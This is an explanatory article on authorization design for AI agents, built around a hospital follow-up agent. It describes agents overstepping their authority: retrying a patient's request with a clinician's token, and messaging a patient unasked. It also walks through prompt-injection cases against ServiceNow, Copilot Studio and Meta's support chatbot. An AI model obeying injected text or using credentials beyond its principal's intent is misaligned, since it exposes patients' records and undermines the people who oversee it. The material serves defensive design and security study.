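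AWS's own services faced the same problem. CloudTrail, which records activity in an account, can write its logs to another account's storage. If the storage's owner lets CloudTrail write there unconditionally, a stranger who knows the storage's name can have CloudTrail deliver logs there too. CloudTrail therefore includes in each request the account it is acting for, and the owner can add a condition that accepts only requests made for certain accounts.

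Like Example Corp, a company that runs follow-up agents for many hospitals needs the same protection between its customers. Inside a single hospital, the principal identified in the token serves the same purpose as the external ID. The patient must not be able to influence which principal the token identifies.

### A patient's request for a lower dose

Suppose the follow-up agent has access tokens for both the patient and the clinician. The patient writes that her tablets make her dizzy and that her doctor agreed to halve the dose. The agent calls the function that changes drug orders. The function rejects the patient's token, so the agent tries again with the clinician's. That token is valid for an agent acting on behalf of a clinician who may prescribe, so the ordering system changes the order.

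The clinician has not ordered the change, but the ordering system cannot detect that the request came from the patient. Developers could create this fault accidentally, since retrying with different credentials looks like a helpful way to recover from an error. An agent should never retry one principal's request with another principal's credentials.

Capabilities would not be enough here either. In Hardy's design, fixed code determines which capability the compiler uses for statistics and which for debugging output. If a language model holds one capability from the patient and another from the clinician and chooses between them, the patient's message can affect the choice. The hospital needs ordinary code to choose the capability based on who signed in to send the message. If the patient started the session, that code would let the model message the clinician about the dizziness but not change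 the order.

### Instructions inside documents

Tymshare's user had to run the compiler, but someone with no account can influence a language model agent by writing a document that it later reads. *Prompt injection* is text in such a document that the agent treats as an instruction. For example, a referral letter could contain a sentence asking for copies of the patient's record to be sent to an outside address. If the clinician asks the agent to summarize the letter, the agent may use her access to send them.

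Choosing the token by session doesn't help in this case. The clinician signed in and asked for the summary, so her token is the right one for that task, but the letter's author added a second task.

A document cannot grant permission, but the agent still needs facts from documents. Zhou and Zhang therefore distinguish choices within an existing permission from changes to that permission. For example, a trusted directory can supply the address of a cardiologist who is already allowed to receive the summary, but adding another recipient requires approval from a person with authority over the record.

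They also warn against relying on restricting the format of an answer. A system might let an outside source reply only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft is approved for release. This leaves little room for hidden instructions, but a false "yes" is enough to release a confidential document. The system still has to check whether the source has authority to approve the release.

### Four cases from 2025 and 2026

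Many agent developers rely on a shared service to obtain users' OAuth tokens, store them and attach them to the agents' calls. *Back to the Future*, presented by Luo, Wang and colleagues at the Black Hat security conference in 2025, reported 16 vulnerabilities in such services. Seven could give one user of an agent access to another user's accounts. In five of those, the service did not check that the person who completed an authorization was the one who had started it, so it could store one user's token under another user's name. The remedy is to send the browser back to the agent after the user approves, so that the service can compare the two identities. Messaging apps often cannot receive the browser back, so their users may have to copy a PIN instead. The other two of the seven arose because services returned the browser to the agent without properly checking the destination.

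The remaining nine faults involved access passing between agents or tools. In three, several agents shared a single OAuth identity, so a user's consent to one agent could cover another without the user knowing. Giving each agent its own identity prevents this. Luo and colleagues reserve the term "confused deputy" for these nine, but the cross-user faults fit Hardy's description just as well, because the service held one person's authority and used it on behalf of another. Microsoft had fixed its faults by the time of the talk, but some smaller vendors had not.

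The second case concerns ServiceNow, which makes software for handling support tickets. AppOmni, a security company, created a test user who could write tickets but could not read anyone else's. An administrator asked an agent to process one of this user's tickets. Text in the ticket led the agent to enlist a more powerful agent, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the user's own. Both agents had the administrator's privileges because ServiceNow's agents run by default with the privileges of whoever starts the interaction. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during the test.

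ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were working as intended, and it changed its documentation but not the default rule about whose privileges count. AppOmni's Aaron Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI" and follows from the default settings. He recommends that a person review each action by tools that edit records or send email, and that companies put harmless and powerful agents in separate teams. AppOmni sells software that monitors such agents, so it benefits from the publicity, but ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour.

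CVE-2026-21520 is a flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), Capsule Security found that text entered in a form could override an agent's instructions and make it send data to an attacker's server. MITRE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), describes the attacker as unauthenticated, so all of the agent's authority came from the organization that had deployed it. The record classes the flaw as command injection, a failure to neutralize special elements in input. That explains how the text took effect, but the text could do harm only because the agent had access to sensitive data and a way to send it out.

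Claw Times (2026) reports that Microsoft patched the flaw on January 15, 2026, but that data could still leak afterwards. Capsule had found a similar problem in Salesforce's Agentforce. Salesforce responded by requiring human confirmation by default before an agent acts through email. A person can now stop the email action, but the agent still has the access that made the attack worthwhile.

The fourth case affected far more people. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported that hackers had taken over Instagram accounts, including the Obama White House account, by asking Meta's support chatbot to change the accounts' email addresses. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 affected people and dates the breach to April 17, 2026, more than six weeks before Meta discovered it. Meta says the true number could be lower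 because the accounts' real owners may have requested some of the password resets it counted.

Meta's explanation differs from the hackers'. According to SecurityWeek, Meta says that the support tool worked properly, but a bug in separate code meant that the system did not check whether the email address belonged to the account, so it sent password-reset links to strangers. If Meta is right, nobody needed to persuade a language model to break a rule, because ordinary code let strangers use Meta's authority to reset other people's passwords. Meta disabled the tool, cancelled the links and reset the affected passwords, and said the tool would return only after it had fixed the fault. Two-factor authentication had protected the users who had turned it on.

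### Choosing the credential outside the model

For the hospital, the simplest defence is to have the code that attaches tokens to calls also choose whose token to use, based on who signed in. Zhou and Zhang describe two similar systems. MiniScope makes calls for the agent without showing it any reusable credentials. In SUDP, the user approves a standard-format description of one operation, and a separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the operation described.

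This stops the agent from changing a dose at the patient's request, but it makes some legitimate tasks harder. To book an appointment for the patient, the agent has to know when the clinician is free. Giving it the clinician's token would also expose the rest of her calendar and perhaps her patients' names. Instead, the hospital can build a small booking service for the agent that returns only the free slots. Tymshare could have protected its billing records in much the same way by giving the compiler access to only the statistics file.

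If the patient and the clinician write in the same thread, the code can switch tokens whenever the sender changes, but the model still reads the patient's earlier messages. When the clinician next writes "go ahead with the changes", the model may include the lower dose that the patient asked for. Giving each principal a separate conversation avoids this. If the hospital wants a shared thread, it should show the clinician the exact drug change before the agent submits it.

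This defence would not have helped in the ServiceNow case. The administrator had started the task, so code that chose credentials by session would have chosen the administrator's, as ServiceNow's agents did. A narrower credential would have helped, because an agent that categorizes one ticket only needs to read that ticket and set its category. A capability design gives the agent a handle to that ticket and nothing else. Text in the ticket could still mention another ticket by number, but the agent could not open that other ticket with the number alone.

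Handles are less convenient when nobody knows in advance what the agent will need. If the clinician asks whether anything in the record explains the patient's dizziness, the agent has to search far more than one document. The hospital could give the agent a handle to this patient's record but no means of sending anything out. A malicious letter in the record could then distort the answer, but it could not make the agent disclose the record to an outsider.

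### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, lets an agent use untrusted documents while limiting what those documents can affect. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes how it works. One language model, the planner, sees only the user's request and writes a short program. Suppose the clinician asks the agent to send a visit summary to the cardiologist named in a referral letter. The program could be:

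```
letter  = read_document("referral letter")
address = extract(letter, "cardiologist's email address")
send(visit_summary, address)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. At the second line, it gives the letter to another language model, which cannot call any tools and only returns the address. If the letter contains a request for a copy of the whole record, the request does not affect the plan, because the planner never reads the letter.

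The letter's author could still put a false address in it, which would leave the plan unchanged but send the summary to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, written in ordinary code, that can check whether the recipient may read the summary. CaMeL calls these labels "capabilities", but the policy only uses them as information for its decision, whereas Hardy's capabilities give access to the programs that hold them.

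The drawback is that the agent completes fewer tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in everyday office tasks. The agent using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that rerunning CaMeL with the policy checks on blocked every attack, but the number of completed tasks collapsed. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded when the agent used a model called MiMo-v2.5. The difference between the two studies suggests that the loss of completed tasks depends heavily on the model and the policies, so a hospital should measure it on its own work.

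One drawback is that policies can block harmless actions. If the policy accepts only addresses from the hospital's directory, the agent can't write to a genuine cardiologist whose address appears only in the letter. CaMeL also has to plan before it sees any data. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, an ordinary agent can work out the structure of a tool's output by looking at it, but CaMeL's planner has to write code for that output in advance. The researchers had to add a description of the output to every tool in their tests. They consider this a modest task that developers do once per set of tools. It should be easier for health records, because FHIR already defines the structure of common record types.

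A better tradeoff between security and task completion may be possible. In the same comparison, *The LLMbda Calculus* found that a system called RANDORI had near-perfect security and completed about as many tasks as the baseline. CaMeL checks its policies when the program calls a tool, which may be halfway through a task. *CaMeLoT* adds a form of logic that lets software verify a plan before the plan runs. This could prevent a hospital's agent from cancelling an old appointment and then finding that it isn't allowed to book the new one.

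All these designs still have difficulty when a user tells the agent to obey a document. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policy checks off, CaMeL's planner wrote a program that carried out whatever the file contained, which let an attacker's text control the tools. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four independently designed systems fail on much the same few cases. In one of these cases, the user tells the agent to make a payment as a document directs. Another case is a flaw in the benchmark, which counts an attack as successful if the agent merely quotes a malicious hotel review.

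The payment case is a limit because the user has handed the decision to whoever wrote the document. A clinician does something similar if she tells the agent to "do what the consultant's letter recommends". Zhou and Zhang suggest that an organization can authorize this in advance for a limited set of actions. The hospital could let the agent book the tests and appointments that a consultant's letter recommends, but require the clinician's approval for any drug.

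CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, which is too simple when an agent has three principals. If the patient asks for a lower dose, the planner trusts her request and writes a program that changes the order, so the failure does not require a malicious document. To prevent this, the labels have to record which principal gave each instruction, and the policy for drug orders has to require an instruction from the clinician. Provenance tracking therefore works best with credentials that code selects based on the session.

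The main defences would perform as follows in four situations at the hospital.

| Situation | Code chooses the token by session | Provenance labels and a policy | Clinician approves the exact action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient asks for a lower dose | Prevents it | Prevent it only if the labels distinguish the principals | Prevents it if she refuses |
| A letter adds a request to send the record elsewhere | Does not prevent it | Prevent it | Prevents it if she notices the recipient |
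| The clinician tells the agent to follow a letter that contains a harmful request | Does not prevent it | Prevent it only if the policy limits what letters may decide | Prevents it if she notices the request |
| The agent misreads the clinician and enters the wrong dose | Does not prevent it | Do not prevent it | Prevents it if she notices the dose |

The approvals in the last column are subject to consent fatigue.

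### Valid tokens and unwanted purposes

With every defence in the table, an agent can still use a token for a purpose that nobody asked for, even if the token has exactly the right scope and belongs to the right principal.

Sometimes this happens because the token carries less detail than the permission behind it. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential that only allows the agent to "send mail". The mail service checks the credential, finds it valid and would deliver any document to anyone. If $P$ is the set of effects that the user approved and $E$ is the set that the credentials and checks allow, the system needs

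$$E \subseteq P$$

and here $E$ is far larger than $P$. The recipient and the document have to be in the credential, or something else has to check them before the message leaves. Zhou and Zhang also propose that each tool come with a description of what it may read, change and send, and to whom, so that software can compare those effects with the permission. Someone has to keep these descriptions current. If a scheduling tool starts to forward patients' names to an outside company, its name and inputs may look the same as before.

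Even when $E \subseteq P$ holds, the agent can do something unwanted. Suppose the clinician lets it read one patient's notes and send that patient messages, so that it can arrange her follow-up. While reading the notes, the agent sees that the patient is overweight and writes to her about the hospital's weight-loss programme. It has used the right token, and it was allowed both to read the notes and to message her. No outsider has planted any text, so provenance labels show nothing suspicious. But the clinician never asked for the message, and the patient may find it hurtful.

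Tighter permissions reduce this problem. The hospital could allow the agent to send only messages based on approved appointment templates, but the agent then couldn't answer an unexpected question about parking. For a drug order, the clinician can approve the exact change, so the approval is hard to use for another purpose. Reading is harder to control, because the same notes can support many tasks and the record service can't track what the agent does with them afterwards. Zhou and Zhang recommend considering how much access each plan requires when choosing among adequate plans. An agent that can book the follow-up from the clinician's request and the calendar doesn't need the notes, so the hospital can leave access to them out of the token for that task.

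## Passing authority on and withdrawing it

The follow-up agent may hand parts of its work to other agents, called *sub-agents*. One could read the visit notes while another compares appointment times. The follow-up agent has to give each sub-agent only the authority its task requires. The patient, the clinician or the hospital may also change their minds while the sub-agents are still working.

### The attenuation condition

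*Attenuation* means narrowing authority when passing it on. Let $A_1$ be the set of actions that the first agent may take, $A_2$ the set for the agent it delegates to, and so on. Attenuation requires

$$A_n \subseteq \dots \subseteq A_2 \subseteq A_1$$

so no agent in the chain can do anything that the first agent could not.

An agent that passes on authority must also pass on the duties attached to it. If the hospital lets the follow-up agent message patients only after a clinician has reviewed the text, a sub-agent that writes the message must also wait for the review. Wei and Xiong therefore let each link in the chain remove actions and add duties or conditions, but never the reverse. They prove that no such chain, however long, can produce an effect outside the original grant. The proof assumes that a checkpoint verifies every credential and compares every action with it.

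*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal without experiments, calls for each agent to pass on only a strict subset of its permissions. The formula above also allows equal sets, which seems more practical because a sub-agent that takes over a whole task needs everything the task requires. The paper's more useful suggestion is to make delegation a separate permission. An agent may be able to do a job without being able to judge who else can do it, so the paper recommends that an outside verifier approve some transfers. A hospital could, for example, let the follow-up agent read visit notes but require approval before it passes them to a sub-agent run by another company.

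### Macaroons in a chain of three agents

With token exchange, an agent must ask the authorization server for every narrower token, but macaroons let it narrow a token itself. A macaroon is a list of restrictions followed by a signature, and anyone who holds it can add restrictions but not remove them. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues designed macaroons for sharing data between cloud services (*Macaroons*, 2014).

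The signature comes from a function called HMAC, which combines a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. The hospital's authorization server starts with a secret key $K$ and a request number $r$, and each new restriction $c_i$ changes the signature:

$$s_0 = \text{HMAC}(K, r), \qquad s_i = \text{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i)$$

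The old signature serves as the key for the new one, and the token carries only the latest.

Suppose the follow-up agent asks a records agent to find out what happened at the last visit, and the records agent asks a medication agent to list the drugs in one note. The token changes as follows.

| Holder | Restriction added before the holder receives the token | What the token allows |
|---|---|---|
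| Follow-up agent | $c_1$: this patient, reading visit notes or booking | Read her visit notes and book appointments |
| Records agent | $c_2$: reading only | Read her visit notes |
| Medication agent | $c_3$: the December 2 note only, until 10:15 | Read that note until 10:15 |

If the medication agent tries to read a note from June, the record service rejects the request because it breaks $c_3$. The agent cannot get around this by deleting $c_3$ from the list. The record service sends the token to the authorization server, which recomputes the signature from $K$ and the remaining restrictions and gets $s_2$. The agent has only $s_3$ and cannot compute $s_2$ from it. Adding a line that says "all notes allowed" also fails, because a request must satisfy every restriction on the list. The follow-up agent keeps its own copy of the wider token, so it can still book the appointment.

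*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) adapts macaroons for AI agents. Each agent adds to the token its name and a list of the permissions it is passing on, and the server allows only actions that appear on every list. If an agent omits its list, the server refuses the request, which is safer than letting sub-agents inherit all of that agent's permissions.

In Veski and colleagues' prototype, adding a restriction took about 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 0.30 for token exchange. The saving hardly matters yet, because a complete request took 10.8 seconds on average and the language models accounted for about 10 of them. The prototype also assumes that the code around each model is trustworthy. A malicious agent could escape its own limits by replacing its name with that of a more privileged agent, although the restrictions it inherited would still apply.

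A macaroon also cannot correct a first token that was too broad. CAPMAS selects the initial permissions whose descriptions most resemble the user's request. In tests with up to 3,176 permissions, it found every permission a task needed about 91% of the time. But if the clinician asks for "everything relevant to her drinking" and the first token covers the treatment programme's notes without the patient's consent, every later token can cover them too.

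Ordinary errors can also widen access, even without an attacker. In *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Tallam (2026) describes a company's AI platform that was meant to confine each user's session to one workspace. When that step failed, the platform silently continued with access beyond the workspace. The developers fixed this by making the request fail whenever the session could not be confined. A hospital's system should likewise reject a request if its software cannot narrow a token to one patient.

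### Shared limits and borrowed authority

Attenuation compares each agent with the one before it, so it does not limit what several sub-agents do together. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates to two purchasing agents and lets each buy one item. Both keep to their limits, and the user ends up with two. If $n_i$ is the number that sub-agent $i$ buys, attenuation guarantees only that each $n_i \le 1$, but the user wanted

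$$\sum_i n_i \le 1$$

The follow-up agent could make the same mistake by asking two sub-agents to find an appointment at different clinics.

The remedy is a shared record of how many permitted appointments remain. Before booking, a sub-agent reserves the one permitted appointment in this record. The system must check the record and make the reservation in a single step, or both sub-agents could see one appointment remaining and each reserve it.

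Retries cause a similar problem. If the booking service does not answer, the first booking may still have succeeded. Conventional software repeats the request with the same identifier, so the service can recognize the duplicate. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may instead change its plan after a timeout, for example by trying another clinic, whose service has no earlier request to match. The hospital should therefore attach the identifier to the task of booking this follow-up, and keep the reservation in place until someone finds out whether the first attempt succeeded.

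A sub-agent may also have authority of its own that the requester lacks. In an example from an article published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, a payer asks a bookkeeping agent to make a payment, and the bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to transfer the money. The article's author, who is developing a competing token standard, argues that only the banking agent should have authority to move money. This keeps a powerful permission away from the bookkeeping agent, but CAPMAS would block the transfer because one agent in the chain lacks the permission.

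For request 4, the change to a drug order, using a separate ordering agent likewise means that the follow-up agent, which also reads messages from patients, doesn't need the permission. But if the ordering agent checks only its caller's identity, the patient could get a lower dose through the two agents, much as ServiceNow's test user reached a restricted ticket. The ordering agent should also require the clinician's signed approval of that specific dose, which the follow-up agent can pass on but cannot create.

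### When one of several principals withdraws

Suppose the clinician and a colleague who covers for her have both authorized the records agent, and the clinician then leaves the case. Many systems would cancel access for the agent and every sub-agent below it, even though the colleague still needs them.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a more precise rule. They draw the grants as a graph $G$, with an arrow from each party to the agents it has authorized. An agent stays authorized as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it from a trusted starting point, such as a clinician. If $\text{reach}(G)$ is the set of agents with such a path, then withdrawing a grant $e$ stops exactly the agents in

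$$\text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\})$$

These are the agents that had a path before the withdrawal and have none after it. The records agent still has a path from the colleague, so it keeps working.

When several grants end together, the program has to remove all of them before it looks for surviving paths. If the clinician and her colleague both withdraw, a program that handles each withdrawal separately will treat the other grant as still in force each time, and will stop nothing. When Liu, Yu and Jiang tested sets of withdrawals on randomly generated graphs, handling them separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets.

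Liu, Yu and Jiang also ran 25 small agent workflows 20 times each. In 320 withdrawals, a shared agent had another source of authority. VERA kept the agent running every time, while the usual method, which cancels everything below the withdrawn grant, stopped it every time. These results show that the software applies the rule correctly and that older methods give different answers. Because the researchers counted an answer as correct when it matched the rule, the tests cannot show that the rule is right for a hospital.

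VERA's rule can give the wrong result when a patient withdraws consent. Suppose she signed a form that let the treatment programme share its notes with the clinician, as in request 2, and the hospital separately authorized the records agent to fetch them. If she then withdraws her consent, the agent remains authorized under the rule because the hospital's grant still leads to it, and it fetches the notes. Liu, Yu and Jiang state that their rule does not cover actions that need approval from every party, or from a minimum number of them.

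A surviving grant should be enough when the principal behind it could have authorized the action alone from the start. The covering colleague could have, but the hospital could not have replaced the patient's consent. Request 2 therefore needs a rule with both "and" and "or":

$$\text{patient} \land (\text{clinician} \lor \text{covering colleague})$$

Each term is true while an unbroken chain of grants leads from that person to the agent. A hospital could use VERA's graph to evaluate each term and ordinary code to combine them, though nobody appears to have tested the two together. The same check for an unbroken chain applies to other withdrawals.

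| Who withdraws what | Grant that remains | Should the agent continue? |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician leaves the case | Her colleague's | Yes, for the colleague's work |
| The patient objects to the agent reading her visit notes | The hospital's | The law usually allows it, but the hospital may agree to stop |
| The patient withdraws consent to share the programme's notes | The hospital's and the clinician's | No new disclosures |
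| The patient no longer wants the follow-up | The hospital's | No |
| The clinician cancels her approval of a new dose | The hospital's | No |

In the second row, the patient's objection does not remove a permission the agent needed. She may still reasonably expect a human to do the work instead, and the hospital should tell her whether it will arrange that.

A macaroon, the kind of token Birgisson and colleagues describe, can include the patient's part of the rule as a *third-party caveat*, which requires fresh proof from another service. The clinician's token could require proof, no more than a minute old, that the hospital's consent register still contains the patient's consent. When the patient withdraws consent, the register stops issuing proofs, and within a minute the token stops working for those notes, whichever sub-agent holds it. However, an outage of the register also blocks access.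 The token should refer to a general consent register so that it does not reveal where the patient was treated.

### Withdrawing authority during a task

A withdrawal takes effect at a service only when notice of it reaches that service. If services check only a token's signature and expiry time, the agent can continue until the token expires. An agent that makes $v$ calls a second with a token that has $T$ seconds left can make up to $vT$ more calls, which is 3,000 calls at ten a second with five minutes left.

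*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) proposes limiting the number of calls instead, so that an agent must renew its authority after, say, 50 calls, however fast it works. In 120 simulated runs, the number of unauthorized calls never exceeded the limit, and in one scenario it was 120 times lower than with expiry times. However, the limit applies to each credential, so ten sub-agents with their own tokens could make 500 calls in total. A slow agent might also keep its authority for a week before using up its 50 calls. A hospital should therefore set both a call limit and an expiry time, but should not rely on either for drug orders, because a single call can do harm.

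For such actions, the service should check with the authorization server every time. CAPMAS works this way, so cancelling a request number immediately stops every token that descends from it. But this also stops parts of the task that nobody objected to, such as booking the appointment. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), another proposal, suggests that the service check every earlier token in the chain. The hospital could then cancel one branch, but the service would have to do more checking on each call.

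Tallam compares three times when a system can check authorization. A check when the task starts is simple but misses later withdrawals. A check at every access catches them but can leave a task half finished. A check before delivery stops the result from going out, but the agent may already have read material it should not have seen. For the treatment programme's notes, the hospital needs to check both at every access and before delivery, because the patient could withdraw consent after the agent reads the notes and before the clinician receives the summary.

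Queued work is easy to overlook. Suppose the agent prepares the insurer's summary in request 5 in the afternoon, and the mail service sends its messages overnight. If the patient asks for a restriction that evening, cancelling the agent's token won't stop the message, because the agent has already finished. The mail service has to check her restrictions again when it sends the message. If the service had already started sending and then lost its connection, the withdrawal can prevent a second attempt, but the first may already have arrived. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the request and its unknown outcome until the receiving service confirms what happened.

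No credential system can recall a message the insurer has received. Inside the hospital, copies may remain in a sub-agent's working text, a draft or a saved summary. Tallam recommends recording which results came from which sources, so that staff can find everything that depended on a particular note. The law partly determines what they must do next, since withdrawing consent may stop new copies without requiring the hospital to delete old ones.

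### Renewed authorization in long-term care

An agent that manages a patient's treatment for months may keep valid permissions after the reasons for them have changed. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, give the example of a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots and requires regular blood tests. When a test is due while she is travelling, the agent postpones it, tells her the last result was good and closes the task. A clinician-approved protocol may allow each step, but closing the task could remove the only reminder that she still needs the test.

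Liu and Liu propose that software outside the agent keep a list of such obligations, each with a deadline and a responsible person. If the deadline is close and nobody has confirmed the test, the software reduces the agent's authority. The agent can still contact the patient and track the test, but it cannot postpone the test again or change the dose. A clinician must review the case and accept responsibility. The agent regains its authority only when a human grants it again for a stated purpose and period.

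The clinician and the patient renew the agent's authority separately. The clinician decides whether letting the agent act is still medically justified, and the patient decides whether she still accepts care from an agent. The patient should be able to withdraw permission for one kind of action and keep it for another, such as refusing automatic rescheduling but accepting reminders. She should be able to do this without going through the agent. If the hospital has no human ready to take over, it must tell her, but it cannot treat the shortage as her consent.

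This covers the agent's unfinished obligations, which token systems leave out. Abruptly withdrawing the agent's authority does not cancel the blood test, but could leave nobody responsible for it. The hospital should stop the agent's actions at once and immediately assign its unfinished obligations to a named clinician.

The proposal dates from November 2026, and nobody has tested it with patients. Its main difficulty is deciding when to require renewal. If the thresholds are too sensitive, the requests will cause consent fatigue, a risk that Liu and Liu acknowledge. They suggest trying the idea first in managing drugs like warfarin, where clinicians already know which tests matter and when.

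### Agents in other organizations

The hospital can cancel its own agents' tokens, but it may have no control over an insurer's agent or one that works for the patient's app. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings by how much governance the agents share. One organization may govern all of them, several organizations may share agreed rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. The framework analyzes risks and controls but does not test a system.

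For the follow-up agent, the settings differ mainly in how far the hospital can enforce a withdrawal. The hospital can directly stop the work of its own sub-agents. With a laboratory or an insurer, the hospital relies on an agreement that requires the partner to act on the notice and pass it on to any sub-agents. The hospital can refuse further requests from an app on the open internet, but it usually cannot make the app's other agents stop using what they already have.

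VERA's tests show how easily a withdrawal of authority can fail to reach agents in another organization. In 880 cases, a withdrawal should have stopped at least one such agent, and a method that used only the first organization's records missed agents in all 880. VERA identified them correctly, but its tests assume that the notice of withdrawal has arrived. Liu, Yu and Jiang leave delivery to other systems and do not solve the problem of a partner that signs contradictory records.

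A hospital should therefore agree with each partner on how quickly a withdrawal must take effect and what the partner will do with queued work. It can test the arrangement by authorizing a task on a fictitious patient's record, withdrawing the authorization halfway through and checking whether any of the partner's agents still request the record.

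## Deciding who may see an answer or a shared memory

The hospital has to consider who will see an agent's answer before the agent gives it, because withdrawing the agent's authority later cannot undo the disclosure. Permission to read a record is not enough, because a clinician can properly let the agent read a patient's visit notes and the agent might then discuss them in a message thread that a billing clerk also reads.

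### Answers in a shared channel

*When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) explains what goes wrong in South's example of the chief financial officer's agent. A junior analyst asks in the channel about the third-quarter compensation budget, and the agent retrieves executive salary schedules along with the budget. The system checks only whether the chief financial officer may see these files, not whether the people who will read the answer may see them.

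Kolhe proposes that the system identify the recipients before the agent retrieves anything. If $R$ is the set of recipients and $V(p)$ is the information that person $p$ may see, the answer may draw only on

$$\bigcap_{p \in R} V(p)$$

which is what all of them may see. Checking first is safer than filtering the finished answer, because a filter has to recognize the salary however the model words it, and a model can't repeat a figure it never received.

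Kolhe works for Okta, which sells software for this calculation, and the article overstates what the check would have prevented. It cites four serious flaws from 2025 as examples of the same problem. In one, an attacker who knew a ServiceNow user's email address could impersonate that user, and so would have passed a recipient check by posing as someone with permission. In two others, in Anthropic and Microsoft products, the agent put confidential data into a web address that led to the attacker's server. A recipient check would have stopped these leaks only if it counted web servers as recipients.

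The rule also becomes more restrictive as the group grows. Suppose each member of a channel may see 90% of a company's documents, and each member's restrictions are independent of the others'. A group of ten may then all see only about 35% of the documents, and a group of twenty about 12%. Colleagues' permissions usually overlap more than this, but one outsider can greatly reduce what the agent may share. If billing staff may not read visit notes, adding a billing clerk to a thread of clinicians stops the agent from discussing any visit notes there. The agent could post the appointment times in the thread and send the clinical details privately to those who may see them.

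The list of recipients can also change after the agent answers. In many chat programs, someone who joins a channel can read earlier messages. The hospital therefore has to hide those messages from new members or check each new member's permissions against what the agent has already posted.

### Whose access a group assistant uses

Claude Tag, an Anthropic product, lets people in a Slack workspace ask the Claude model for help in their channels. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude works there through service accounts that an administrator sets up. Everyone who asks in a channel gets the same access, so the administrator effectively decides in advance what the whole channel may see. By default, anyone in the workspace can ask, even without a Claude account.

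Users can also connect their own accounts, such as a calendar. Anthropic's rules for these depend on where the request comes from.

| Situation | Access that Claude uses |
|---|---|
| A user approves a task in a channel that needs her own accounts | Hers, for her requests only |
| Somebody else asks in the same channel | The channel's |
| Claude starts work in a channel on its own | The channel's |
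| A user asks in a group direct message | Hers, after she allows it |
| A user asks in a one-to-one direct message | Hers |

These rules prevent the leak in South's example, because Claude cannot use the chief financial officer's accounts to answer the analyst's question. But if the chief financial officer asks the question herself, Claude uses her access. Although only she can open the detailed record of the work, Anthropic warns that everyone in the channel can read what Claude posts there, so she has to consider the other readers before she approves the task.

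OpenAI's connector between ChatGPT and Slack can search only the conversations its user can open. It is a personal tool rather than a group assistant, and at first only that user sees its answers. ServiceNow's agents also, by default, use the access of whoever starts the task.

In a hospital, channel-wide access suits a scheduling channel whose service account can open only the clinic's calendar. It is a poor fit for patient records because a channel's members rarely all treat the same patients.

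An administrator can also limit who may ask Claude questions. Anthropic says that Claude then ignores requests from excluded members, but the limit does not stop them from reading its replies to others.

### Labels with owners and readers

Calculating what recipients have in common requires knowing who may see each document. But an agent constantly writes new documents, such as summaries, for which nobody has set permissions. *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (Myers and Liskov, 2000) gives a way to derive these permissions from those of the sources.

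In their model, each piece of data carries a *label*, which is a set of policies. Each policy has an owner and a list of readers whom that owner allows. Someone may read the data only if every policy allows it, so the effective readers are the people on every owner's list. The treatment programme's notes and the visit notes could have these labels:

| Data | Patient's list | Hospital's list | Effective readers |
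|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment notes | Patient, programme staff | Patient, clinician, programme staff, billing | Patient, programme staff |
| Visit notes | Patient, clinician | Patient, clinician, billing | Patient, clinician |

Data derived from two sources carries the policies of both. If $L_T$ and $L_V$ are the labels of the treatment notes and the visit notes, the label of a summary that draws on both is

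$$L_T \cup L_V$$

This label has four policies, two of them owned by the patient. Software can drop the hospital's policy for the treatment notes, because everyone on its list for the visit notes is also on the longer list. It has to keep both of the patient's policies. One of them excludes the clinician, the other excludes programme staff, and billing appears on neither. The effective readers are therefore

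$$\{\text{patient, programme staff}\} \cap \{\text{patient, clinician}\} = \{\text{patient}\}$$

and the summary may go only to her. The clinician can't receive it even though she wrote some of the notes behind it. She can have a summary of the visit notes alone, provided that the agent prepares it without reading the treatment notes.

That condition is stricter for a language model than for ordinary software. Myers and Liskov designed Jif, a programming language whose compiler checks before a program runs that no value ends up somewhere with a looser label. Nobody can reliably trace a sentence from a language model to one of the documents it read, so everything the model writes after reading both sets of notes needs both sets of restrictions. In a long conversation, restrictions accumulate until there is almost nobody the agent may tell anything. The hospital can avoid this by starting a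 fresh conversation for each task and giving the model only the sources the task needs.

"Programme staff" and "clinician" are roles that each cover several people, and in the model anyone who can act in a listed role counts as a reader. A doctor who works at both the clinic and the programme would satisfy every policy and could read the summary. If the hospital does not want this, it can make her sign in under one role at a time.

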